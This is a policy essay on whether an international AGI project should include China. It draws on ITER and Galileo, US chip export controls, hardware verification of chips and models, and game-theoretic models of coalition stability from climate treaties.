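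### What China gained from ITER

China joined ITER, the international fusion project, partly to learn. Huo Yuping, a Chinese scientist who argued for membership, said that China hoped to train its own experts and become one of the first countries to build a fusion reactor, according to Caixin's *Experimental International Reactor Powers China’s Dreams of Limitless Energy* (2020). Opponents thought Chinese fusion research was too weak to benefit, and compared joining to sending elementary school students to college. Huo urged the government to spend as much on fusion at home as it spent on ITER.

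The best-documented gain is in superconducting strand, the fine wire in ITER's magnets, which carries current without resistance when extremely cold. The ITER Organization's *ASIPP successfully qualified first toroidal field conductor sample* records that a Chinese institute made a test conductor in 2008 with niobium-tin strand from a foreign supplier, OST. Two years later, ITER certified the manufacturing process of Western Superconducting Technologies, a company in Xi'an. The company then made China's whole share, 174 tons of niobium-titanium strand and 35 tons of niobium-tin. *Completion of Superconducting Strand Manufacturing for ITER* (2017), from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, credits the project with making the country self-sufficient in this kind of strand.

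The ministry had reason to present ITER as a success, but the ITER Organization's *China completes its superconducting strand program* (2017) also says that working with its staff and with other suppliers around the world helped make the Chinese industry world-class. The company has since made more than 20 tons of strand for CRAFT, a fusion research facility in China, according to Shi, Guo and colleagues in *Development of Internal Tin Nb3Sn Strand for CRAFT in WST*. China therefore used a skill it had developed for ITER in a national project.

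China may also have learned from one of ITER's failures. In 2011 engineers found that a steel pipe meant to hold magnet conductor had lost much of its ability to stretch in extreme cold. All About Industries' *China Uses Innovative "Super Steel" in the Construction of a Fusion Reactor* presents this as the start of 12 years of research that led to a stronger steel, which China is using in BEST, its new experimental reactor.

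ITER's contribution to Chinese fusion as a whole is a matter of inference. *The frontier and perspective for tokamak development* (Li, Ni and Lu, 2019) calls ITER's technologies the foundation of China's plans but also credits domestic work. According to the Deccan Herald, ITER physicist Richard Pitts told reporters that China had learned a great deal at ITER and was now using that knowledge to make its own advances. The same article says that China worked closely with France on its most modern tokamak (a doughnut-shaped fusion machine) and ran joint experiments with American researchers. *Fusion and China's Quest for Energy Independence* (Goodrich, 2025) attributes China's progress to state funding, long-term planning and the country's own machines, and does not mention ITER.

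ITER is not yet running, and so far its members have mainly learned from it how to design and make parts. Some of China's achievements therefore cannot have come from running it. EAST, a Chinese tokamak, held plasma at 100 million degrees Celsius for about ten seconds in 2020 and for more than 1,000 seconds by 2025. China also had a head start on its ITER conductor, because the institute that developed it used technology from building EAST.

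Members would probably gain know-how faster from an AGI project. China needed factories and about a decade to master superconducting strand, but an engineer could try a new training method as soon as a computing cluster was free.

### Galileo: admitted, then sidelined

China agreed in September 2003 to invest €200 million in Galileo, the Taipei Times (2005) reported. Of this, €70 million was for development and €130 million for deployment, according to Times Higher Education. In October 2004 a Chinese state centre joined the Galileo Joint Undertaking, the body that managed development, and three Chinese experts began work in its Brussels office in April 2005. The first contracts for Chinese companies were for uses of the signal, such as in land transport and on fishing vessels, and not for the satellites.

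Under the UK government's *Co-operation Agreement On a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2007), China would need a separate agreement to access Galileo's security features, its critical controls, classified information and the Public Regulated Service, an encrypted signal for governments. Europe had neither promised China this access nor ruled it out.

China asked for Galileo's encrypted service anyway. In June 2006, SpaceNews reported that European transport ministers were leaning towards excluding China from the authority that would own the system from 2007. By August 2007, the cooperation agreement had still not come into force.

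By the time the ministers met, China had told the Europeans that it would expand BeiDou, its own system of three satellites, to cover the world, and that it might broadcast its military signal on the frequencies planned for Galileo's encrypted service and a future American military signal. Anyone who jammed one signal would then jam the other. Some European officials suspected that China was using this threat to gain access to the encrypted service. Brian Weeden, a former US Air Force officer, later saw the overlap as an example of China holding a grudge, according to Inside GNSS's *Remembrance of Things Past*. BeiDou reached global coverage in 2020. *China's BeiDou* (Sewall, Vandenberg and Malden, 2023) reports that it had become the largest system of its kind, with 45 operational satellites.

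Exclusion did not cause China to start BeiDou, which began in 1993 and launched its first satellites in 2000, according to eoPortal. The 2003 agreement already described the programme as advanced. Sewall and colleagues write that China built BeiDou mainly for military purposes, so China would probably have wanted its own system even as a full member of Galileo. China had also announced BeiDou's expansion before the ministers' discussion, so the discussion can't have caused it, although China may have seen the decision coming.

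There is also little sign that China learned to build navigation satellites through its membership. It ordered 18 to 20 atomic clocks from Temex, a Swiss company that also supplied Galileo, but this was an ordinary purchase that the Swiss government approved. SpaceNews reported that the clocks were about a third as accurate as Galileo's rubidium clocks and similar to one Temex designed for a Russian satellite in the mid-1990s. Temex could not sell China its best clocks without permission from the European Space Agency, which owned the technology. The company's head expected Chinese scientists to match its rubidium clocks within three or four years anyway.

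Galileo is better evidence of how a partner comes to feel wronged than of how much technical knowledge it gains. Europe put off the most important question, access to the encrypted service, and then disappointed China, which by then had staff in the Galileo office and a competing system of its own. The same mistake would do more harm in an AGI project, because Chinese engineers might already have learned the project's methods by the time their government lost its say. If the founders did not intend to give China the model weights, for example, they would do better to write that into the treaty before China joined.

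### Limiting what members learn

Members could limit what rivals learn by supplying sealed components with agreed connections. On the space station, partners can attach a module if its docking port, power and data connections fit, without sharing its full internal design. In an AGI project, the American side could supply the training software in the same way, and other members would see only its inputs and outputs.

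If some components were sealed, members would have to trust software they could not inspect. China might fear that the Americans had hidden something in it to make the finished model loyal to the United States. Sealing would also slow the work. When a training run failed, engineers might need to trace the fault through several components, including some they had no permission to open.

A project could instead give each member separate work, as ITER does. China might build data centres and test models while others trained them. Dividing the work could slow the project, though. ITER's builders expected to finish construction in 2016, but it will not be fully operational until 2039, and its estimated cost has risen from $10 billion to about $20 billion. Caixin attributes delays partly to problems with components and disputes over design. Dividing the work is only part of the explanation, because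 part of the latest delay came from a decision to change the material of the reactor's inner wall, according to the Congressional Research Service. China might also resent being given the routine jobs. The United States passed a law to avoid being given such jobs at ITER.

Members could also use a model without having its weights, through a central service like the one in Belfield's plan. His alternative, giving copies to licensed bodies, could make responses faster, but inspectors would have to make sure that nobody passed the copies on or retrained them to do dangerous things. He compares this to monitoring nuclear power plants so that nobody diverts the plutonium. A central service avoids that problem, but members would have to trust the host not to cut them off.

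Members without the weights would want to know that the model in use is the one they tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how a chip could prove this. The chip runs the tested model in a protected area, computes a short fingerprint of its weights and code, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. An inspector then compares it with the fingerprint of the model in use. If the two match, the model is the same. The inspector never sees the weights. According to the paper, the method is nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state. Inspectors could instead run the tests alongside the developers, but they would need access to the code and would learn more.

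*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that rivals could jointly research encryption for model weights and ways for outsiders to check a developer's security. Each developer would keep its actual defences secret.

### What membership would add

China already learns a great deal from abroad, so know-how transfer is an argument against including it only to the extent that membership would teach it more. A capable competitor can copy a technology from published research alone. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, published papers describing its powerful new magnets, and the following summer a Shanghai start-up published a paper on a very similar one, according to the Deccan Herald. Dennis Whyte, a co-founder of Commonwealth, said this took great skill in manufacturing as well as reverse engineering.

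| Knowledge | How China can get it now | What membership could add |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Downloads open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese | Nothing if the project keeps its weights, everything if members receive copies |
| Training methods | Reads papers and studies open models | Unpublished methods, soon after their discovery |
| Failed experiments | Mostly repeats them | A record of what not to try |
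| Engineering practice | Trains its own models | Experience with larger clusters than China has |
| Model behaviour | Trains models on the outputs of stronger ones | Outputs of models that the project keeps from the public |

Membership would add most to a rival's knowledge of training methods, failed experiments and engineering practice, which are also the hardest to keep from members. One rough calculation assumes that methods keep improving at the MIRI draft's rate of about threefold a year, that China is seven months behind entirely because its methods are worse, and that membership closes the gap at once. On those assumptions, China would gain as much as if it had 1.9 times as many chips. The United States would still have far more computing power for AI.

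The loss would be larger if AI systems sped up research. If methods improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, a seven-month gap would be equivalent to having 3.8 times as many chips. American companies may also have private methods that are further ahead than their public models suggest.

Know-how goes out of date as long as the project keeps improving, because engineers who leave know only the methods in use when they left. But if the project pauses to work on safety, those methods remain its best, and a former member country that kept developing AI could use them to catch up.

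## Chip export controls and an invitation to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. An inclusive project would give China a share in what would probably be the world's largest cluster of those chips. A US president who invited China would have to relax the controls, make an exception for the project, or keep its chips out of the Chinese government's reach.

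Chips are also the part of the American lead most likely to survive a leak. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If a joint project moved a ninth of the American chips to China and then broke up, the United States would have only four times as much.

### What Chinese companies may buy

US policy has changed direction several times since the start of 2025. In January the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. After meeting Xi later in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips.

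The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set the terms in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Officials now decide case by case on chips, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X, that fall below certain limits on processing speed and memory bandwidth. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders and that China will receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers have received. An American laboratory must test samples, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Officials still refuse licences by default for faster chips and for sales to Chinese companies' operations in other countries.

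*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in July that a Commerce official had told Congress that few H200s had reached China so far. By then, Beijing was the main obstacle. The Chinese government planned to let its leading companies buy a limited number, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026).

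In November, around 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several big Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. Chinese companies can still apply to buy H200s under US law, but Nvidia has announced no plans to send more.

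### The rule that preceded the Shenzhen meeting

The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that on 16 November, as Trump began his trip to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the administration issued a new rule tightening the controls. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting.

The rule deals with a gap in the earlier controls, which let Chinese companies rent the best chips in other countries when they could not import them. In guidance published on 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said exporters needed a licence to supply a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, but it let data centres keep using the chips they already had. The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will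 supply Chinese companies with a "significant volume" of computing power. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The restriction does not cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of chip speed. About 570 chips at the speed limit in the January rule would reach that threshold. Data centres that work together as one system count as a single site. By the MIRI draft's figures, that many chips could pass the draft's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about three weeks. The rule therefore restricts large Chinese training runs but would not be strict enough to enforce a halt.

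Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government considers likely to pass them on to China. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. These changes could affect a large part of China's computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting it overseas and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

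### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes turning export controls into a treaty whose terms any country could meet. Under this Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries whose AI rules had passed inspection by an international agency. Those rules would cover security, safety testing and notice of frontier training runs. Belfield modeled the agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to countries that fail to meet international safeguards.

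The treaty could start with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which control the chip supply chain. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, already brings some of them together. The treaty would apply to fewer than 1 percent of high-end chips, because the rest go into phones and ordinary computers.

Belfield proposes introducing the agreement in four phases. Governments would first give every advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could begin with reports from six companies. They would then make each holder responsible for passing chips only to approved buyers, and check a random sample. In the third phase, manufacturers would build controls into the chips themselves. In the fourth, members would stop supplying countries that refused to take part.

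The built-in controls matter most for a joint project. To check a chip's location, an auditor's computer would send it a coded challenge and time the reply. A chip that was farther away than its owner claimed would take too long to answer. Manufacturers could also limit how fast chips exchange data, so nobody could combine them into a cluster big enough for frontier training.

Under multiparty control, a training run could start only after every designated party had approved it with a cryptographic signature, so each party would have a veto. A separate control, remote enforcement, would make a chip slow down or stop unless it kept receiving signed permission. A joint project would need both, because approval at the start would not stop a run that a member took over partway through.

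Belfield thinks an inspection agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. He cites hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to the export controls and fears of Chinese espionage. But he points out that the agreement he proposes would at least give China a way to earn access to advanced chips. He wrote before the United States began licensing exports of H200 chips to China, which gave China some access without inspections of its AI development.

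### Three ways to combine controls with an invitation

An inclusive project could keep its chips under joint control, deliver them to China in stages, or give China access only to finished models.

| Approach | What China would get | What it could keep if it left | How other members could detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared chips abroad or under joint locks | Computing time and a say over training runs | No chips if they are abroad, locked chips if they are in China | Location checks, guards at the site, unapproved workloads |
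| Controls eased in steps | Its own advanced chips, in growing numbers | Every chip delivered so far | Registry, random audits, inspections of data centres |
| Permanent controls, with model access | Use of finished models through a central service | Saved outputs, which could help train Chinese models | Unusual patterns of use |

A host for shared chips that both the US and Chinese governments trusted would be hard to find. The MAGIC proposal suggested Singapore as a neutral site, but Singapore is now one of the five countries that Washington suspects of passing chips to China. Even a trusted host could take one side in a dispute and shut the other out. The November rule would not block the plan outright, since officials can still license data centres that serve Chinese companies.

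Joint locks would protect each side against a training run it had not approved, but they would also change who controls the project. Under MacAskill's plan, for example, the United States could no longer use its majority of the votes to order one if China's signature were also required. Each government would have to accept that the other could stop the project at any time.

Controls built into the chips would also have to withstand tampering by a government with its own chip laboratories, and Belfield expects them to take years to develop. Chips in China would be easier to tamper with than chips in a third country, where an attacker would first have to get past the guards. A location check could reveal that someone had moved a chip but could not recover it.

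**Easing controls in steps would limit the risk of each delivery.** If each step gave China chips equal to 10 percent of its initial computing power, and it left after three steps, it would have 30 percent more computing power. That is worth about three months of progress if methods improve threefold a year, as the MIRI draft assumes. The other members could keep each step small enough that China would lose more in future deliveries than it gained by leaving.

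The incentive to stay in the project could last because, as Belfield notes, advanced chips soon become outdated and are hard to stockpile. A country that broke the rules would keep its old chips but miss the next generation. Missing new chips would matter less close to AGI, when China might need only one more training run and have no reason to care about chips due two years later.

A registry of American-designed chips would also omit chips made in China. The Chinese government could use every imported chip as promised while training a secret model on domestic ones. As Chinese production grew, inspectors would see a shrinking share of the country's computing power unless they could count chips at Chinese factories.

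If China received only access to the project's models, it would have no chips to seize and no vote on what the project built. This would be closer to an allied project with a foreign customer than to an inclusive one. It would also offer China little at present, because Chinese companies are only three to nine months behind and would soon have most of the same abilities anyway. The offer would become more valuable if the project pulled far ahead.

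Chinese developers could also use the service for distillation. Anthropic tries to prevent this by refusing to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they are based, as its head of national security told the US Senate (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). A project that had promised China access could not refuse such companies. It could limit the number of queries and look for accounts that seemed to be collecting training data, but a patient user could spread the queries over many accounts.

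### How good Chinese chips are

The value of American chips to China depends on what China can make itself. Anthropic's Chhabra said in December 2025 that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers probably made around a hundred times as many of the American-designed ones. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and supports strict controls, but Chhabra took the figures from US officials' testimony in June 2025.

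Together those figures would mean that new American-designed chips provide about 400 times as much computing power as new Chinese ones. That is hard to reconcile with a total American advantage of about nine to one, unless China relies heavily on foreign chips. In the Institute for Progress forecast, about 60 percent of China's advanced computing power in 2027 comes from Chinese chips and legal imports. Either Chinese production will grow very fast or the hundredfold estimate was too high.

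Chinese factories still lack extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and export restrictions keep them out of China. Without them, according to Chhabra, China struggles to mass-produce chips at the 7-nanometre level or better.

There have been signs of progress since then. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market. But both governments were restricting American competitors, so these sales are weak evidence of the chips' quality. In July, analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing was allowing some H200 purchases to temporarily relieve Chinese companies' shortage of computing power for training AI models.

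### What the controls are worth in a negotiation

Lifting the controls may be the strongest offer the United States could make. China has plenty of engineers, and by Chhabra's figures it added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. Chips are the main thing it lacks. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington enforced the November rule. The threat suggests that overseas computing power matters to Beijing.

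The H200s in Hong Kong suggest that some chips would have little bargaining value, since Beijing is unlikely to accept inspections in return for chips it was already refusing to import. It might accept them for Blackwell chips, or for the machines to make its own chips. But the machines would be the most dangerous concession, because China could keep using them to make chips after leaving the project.

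The opposing view is that the controls make Beijing distrust any American offer. A government that relied on American chips instead of its own would be vulnerable if Washington later cut off the supply. China condemned the November rule as "typical economic coercion" that ran counter to the two countries' common understandings, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). Beijing's limits on H200 imports, which protect the Chinese chip industry, are consistent with this fear. As that industry improves, the United States will have less to offer.

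So far, though, the new rule has not ended cooperation. On 24 November China extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had imposed the ban in December 2024 in retaliation for American chip controls, and suspended it after Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in 2025. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retained a "re-escalation switch". Xi also wants calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and China's patience may not last beyond it.

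China can use its mineral exports to seek better chips without accepting any limits on its AI. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and its controls on mineral exports helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. The United States has already allowed H200 sales without getting inspections of Chinese AI development in return. If it gives up more chip controls to settle trade disputes, it will have fewer left to exchange for inspections.

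An American offer would also need to be credible. Washington allowed H200 sales in January, then restricted overseas computing in November. The Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than the Commerce Department, wrote the November rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that different US agencies have "different practices". Before giving up its own frontier training, China would probably want a treaty that fixed the delivery dates and specified the exact conditions under which the United States could suspend deliveries.

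## Which coalitions hold together

Even a treaty with fixed delivery dates would not ensure that China, the United States or any other member stayed in a joint project. No court can hold a government to an agreement it wants to leave, so the project lasts only if its members prefer to stay. Environmental economists have studied this problem for decades, because each country that agrees to cut pollution is tempted to leave the cuts to the others.

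*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) uses a stability test that d'Aspremont and co-authors devised in 1983 for cartels, groups of companies that agree on prices. A coalition is internally stable if no member gains by leaving and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. It is stable if it meets both conditions.

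### Why voluntary agreements stay small

A simple model shows why these coalitions tend to be small. Suppose several states can each hold back dangerous AI development, for example by training smaller models or testing them for longer. Each unit of restraint by any state benefits every state by *b*. A state that restrains itself by *q* gives up (*c*/2)*q*², so it gives up more for each extra unit than for the last.

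A state acting alone adds restraint until it would lose as much from one more unit as it would gain, which happens at *q* = *b*/*c*. A coalition of *k* states counts the gains to all its members, so each member chooses *kb*/*c*.

A member that leaves cuts its own restraint to *b*/*c* and saves (*k*² − 1)*b*²/2*c*. But total restraint falls by 2(*k* − 1)*b*/*c*. Half of that is the leaver's own cut, and the other half comes from the remaining members, who now have one state fewer to consider. The fall costs the leaver 2(*k* − 1)*b*²/*c*. Its net gain from leaving is therefore

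(*b*²/2*c*)(*k* − 1)(*k* − 3).

No member wants to leave if (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0, so at most three states stay.

The table shows the results for ten states when *b* and *c* are both 1.

| Members | Total restraint | Member's payoff if it stays | Member's payoff if it leaves | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
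| 7 | 52 | 27.5 | 39.5 | 12 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 | 31.5 |

Without any agreement, total restraint is 10 and each state gets 9.5. All ten states would be far better off in a full coalition, but each would do better still by leaving if the other nine stayed. A coalition of three is stable, but it raises total restraint only to 16.

The published models give similar results. Grabisch and colleagues report that Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), found that typically two or three countries would join, and that a later version of the model allowed at most four. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus calls this the small coalition paradox and finds that the limit does not depend on the number of countries or the damage from each ton of carbon. In the model above, the limit does not depend on *b* either,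 so convincing governments that AI is more dangerous would make each more careful but would not persuade a fourth state to stay.

### A penalty for staying outside

Now suppose that every outsider suffers a loss *t*. A member stays if

(*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 2*tc*/*b*².

For ten members the left side is 63, so the penalty *t* must be at least 31.5 times *b*²/*c*, which is more than three-quarters of what each state gains when all ten cooperate. If each unit of restraint became twice as valuable, the penalty would have to be four times as large, because members would also ask more of each other.

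Nordhaus proposed this kind of penalty for climate policy. Members of his climate club would set a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated the choices of 15 regions at four carbon prices and at tariffs from zero to 10 percent.

No region joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, tariffs of 2 to 3 percent were enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5 percent tariff achieved more than 90 percent of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every region, because the cost of membership rose steeply with the carbon price and the cost of staying out did not. When Nordhaus started a simulation with the countries that had accepted binding limits under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the coalition always collapsed without tariffs.

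In his example, the United States is deciding whether to join after all other high-income countries have joined at $25 a ton. It would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside without a tariff, but $44.1 billion better off inside with a 4 percent tariff. Avoiding the other members' tariffs accounts for $15.6 billion of the difference, and charging tariffs to the countries still outside accounts for the other $36.7 billion.

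### Chips and models instead of tariffs

Several writers have applied the idea to AI, with chips in place of tariffs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) credits Trager and others with a "club approach", in which countries get the best chips only if they accept oversight of computing. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would work in much the same way.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies, which together contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep chips and cloud computing from countries that refused to do the same. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply of both.

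MIRI's governance team proposes a halt with a similar structure. Members would deny chips to non-members and ban imports of their AI services. In return for joining, states could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes. Richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring.

Neither O'Keefe nor MIRI estimates how large the penalty would have to be. A country that could build AGI would give up a lot by halting frontier training, so a halt is probably more like the $100 carbon price than the $25 one.

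Chip denial also costs the countries that impose it. One of Nordhaus's conditions for a successful club is that members can exclude or penalise outsiders cheaply, and in his model a small tariff even makes members richer. A chip embargo, however, loses sales for members' companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that the club approach could significantly affect the American semiconductor industry. A member whose companies were losing money would be tempted to make exceptions, and outsiders would know it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, similarly argues that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility in climate treaties.

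Withholding models costs less than withholding chips, but only if the developer can tell which users to cut off and keep serving the rest. After the US order of June 2026, Anthropic cut off all users because it could not verify nationality in real time, according to Brookings. A coalition that planned to withdraw model access as a penalty would first need a way to identify users.

**A penalty can persuade a state to join only if the state is allowed to join.** The United States already restricts chip exports to China. In the model, *t* is the difference between being outside and being inside, so the restrictions give China a reason to join only if joining would end them. An allied project that refused to admit China on any terms could still slow Chinese development, but it could not use chips to get China to accept its rules. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should be members.

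The penalty for leaving is smaller if a state can take assets with it. If a departing member keeps chips, model weights or know-how worth *a*, it loses only *t* − *a*, and if *a* is larger than *t*, membership has made leaving more attractive. O'Keefe warns that generous sharing could have this effect if a country could leave with chips and weights. Under MIRI's plan, a state that withdrew would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its AI clusters, and other members could still act against it if it later raced towards superintelligence. Grabisch and colleagues find that charging a country for leaving can make larger coalitions stable. But no government can return know-how, so a project would have to offset its value with a larger penalty elsewhere.

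Payments between members can also make a coalition unstable. In an example from Nordhaus, three countries divide a surplus of 300 by majority vote. They might start with 100 each, but two could then vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could offer one of them a better deal, and so on without end. Nordhaus therefore leaves payments out of his club. An AGI project could hardly do the same, because a promised share of the profits is one of the main reasons for states without AI companies to join. Its founders could reduce the risk by fixing the shares in the treaty, so that no majority could change them later.

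### The right two or three states

A limit of three members is discouraging for climate policy, because many countries emit carbon. It matters less for AGI while only two or three states can race to build it. If the United States and China were the only two, an agreement between them would double total restraint in the model from 2 to 4, with *b* and *c* set to 1. Either state would lose 0.5 by leaving, even without a penalty. A third capable state could join and would gain nothing by leaving.

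An allied project could have ten members and still include only one of the two countries racing to build AGI. In climate research, Pavlova and de Zeeuw (reviewed by Grabisch and colleagues) modeled countries that differ from one another and found that large coalitions could be stable, but only if they included countries that contributed little to solving the problem. Governments with no frontier developer might be just as likely to stay in an AGI project, since they would have almost nothing to give up.

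These governments can still matter if they control the supply of chips. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have little frontier AI development to hold back, but their cooperation determines how large a penalty the coalition can impose. A coalition meant to stop a race therefore needs the racing countries as members and the chip suppliers' help with enforcement. MIRI considers the United States and China necessary, along with supply-chain countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. An allied project would include the United States and the suppliers but not China. A project of only the United States and China would need separate agreements with the suppliers to deter other countries from racing.

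Differences in power do not necessarily prevent agreement. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies the theory to orbital debris, cites earlier work in which differences in costs and benefits allowed larger coalitions. In Nordhaus's simple model, countries of different sizes form pairs, the largest with the second-largest. He suggests the 2014 climate agreement between the United States and China might be an example.

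In AI, the two largest powers are also each other's main competitors. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that states' incentives to sign may depend sensitively on the capability gap between the leader and the next state. A leader that expects to win gives up more by stopping than a follower does. Washington could therefore find an agreement attractive when the gap is narrow and find the same agreement unattractive a year later if the gap has widened.

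A coalition of two could also hold together and still fail. In the climate models, an outsider's emissions add to the damage but do not cancel what members have achieved. MIRI argues that a single careless project could nullify everyone else's restraint by building superintelligence. If so, an agreement between the United States and China would be enough only while no third state could build superintelligence. As chips spread and training methods improve, more states will have to join, and the limit of three will start to matter.

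### When leaving brings a lead

In the climate model, a country leaves to avoid the cost of cutting emissions. A state that left an AGI agreement would also hope to get ahead of the others. Suppose leaving raises its chance of being first to AGI by *p*, and being first is worth *V*. Its gain from leaving becomes

(*b*²/2*c*)(*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) + *pV* − *t*.

For two states with *b* and *c* at 1, the first term is −0.5. If leaving raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points and the prize is worth 20, *pV* is 2, and the agreement fails unless the penalty is at least 1.5. With three members the first term is zero, so without a penalty any increase in the chance of winning breaks the coalition. The climate result that two or three states will cooperate voluntarily is therefore too optimistic for AGI.

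*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reaches a related conclusion with a simple model of two blocs. It defines the most stable agreement as the one that would least increase the first defector's chance of winning the race. By that standard, a shared laboratory is risky if each member can leave with the latest methods. A project that kept its chips under joint control would be safer, because a departing state would need time to build its own cluster.

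Whether a country gains by leaving also depends on how the other members respond. The small-coalition result assumes that they keep cooperating without it. Grabisch and colleagues describe another branch of the literature, which assumes that the whole agreement collapses as soon as one country leaves. In the table's example, a country that left a coalition of ten would then get 9.5 instead of 81.5. Staying is worth 50, so all ten would stay even without a penalty for leaving. In a third approach, each country works out who else would leave after it.

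It is more realistic to assume that a joint project between two AGI powers would collapse if either left. If China left and resumed frontier training, the United States would be unlikely to keep holding back alone. Both governments would know this beforehand, which gives each a reason to stay. But the prospect of collapse deters leaving only if the other side notices the departure before the leaver has a decisive lead.

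Repeated dealings often help states cooperate, because a country that cheats today can expect to suffer for it later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models whether countries join an AI agreement and comply with it, suggests that repeated renewal could make agreement easier for this reason. The effect would fade close to AGI, when a government might believe one successful breach would put it beyond punishment.

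### Retaliation and the choice of founders

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and he would have the treaty prohibit retaliation. Hagen and Schneider (2021) allow for retaliation and find that trade sanctions then make membership less attractive in coalitions below a threshold size and more attractive in larger ones. They warn in *Small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions* (2022) that sanctions can undermine a small club.

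To see why, suppose the model above again has ten states, with *b* and *c* at 1, and each member imposes a loss of 3.5 on each outsider. A lone outsider facing nine members would lose 31.5, just enough to make a coalition of ten stable. Without retaliation, the coalition could grow to that size one state at a time. Now suppose each outsider retaliates by imposing a loss of 2 on every member. A member of a four-state coalition loses 12 to the six outsiders. If it left, it would lose 10.5 to the three remaining members but gain 1.5 from doing less, a net loss of 9, so it leaves. A five-state coalition holds because staying is just as good as leaving, and larger coalitions also hold. The coalition therefore has to start with at least five members.

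Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, are more optimistic. They also let outsiders retaliate, but they find that every country eventually joins, even if the European Union starts the club alone. This may be partly because they assume that the founders follow the club's rules, while Hagen and Schneider study coalitions that last only if members choose to stay. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also assume that leaving harms a country's reputation more as the club grows.

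Their most useful result for an AGI project is about the founders. For each founding group, they looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join.

| Founders | Highest carbon price | Cut in global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | $36 | 13.4% |
| European Union and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
| European Union, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |

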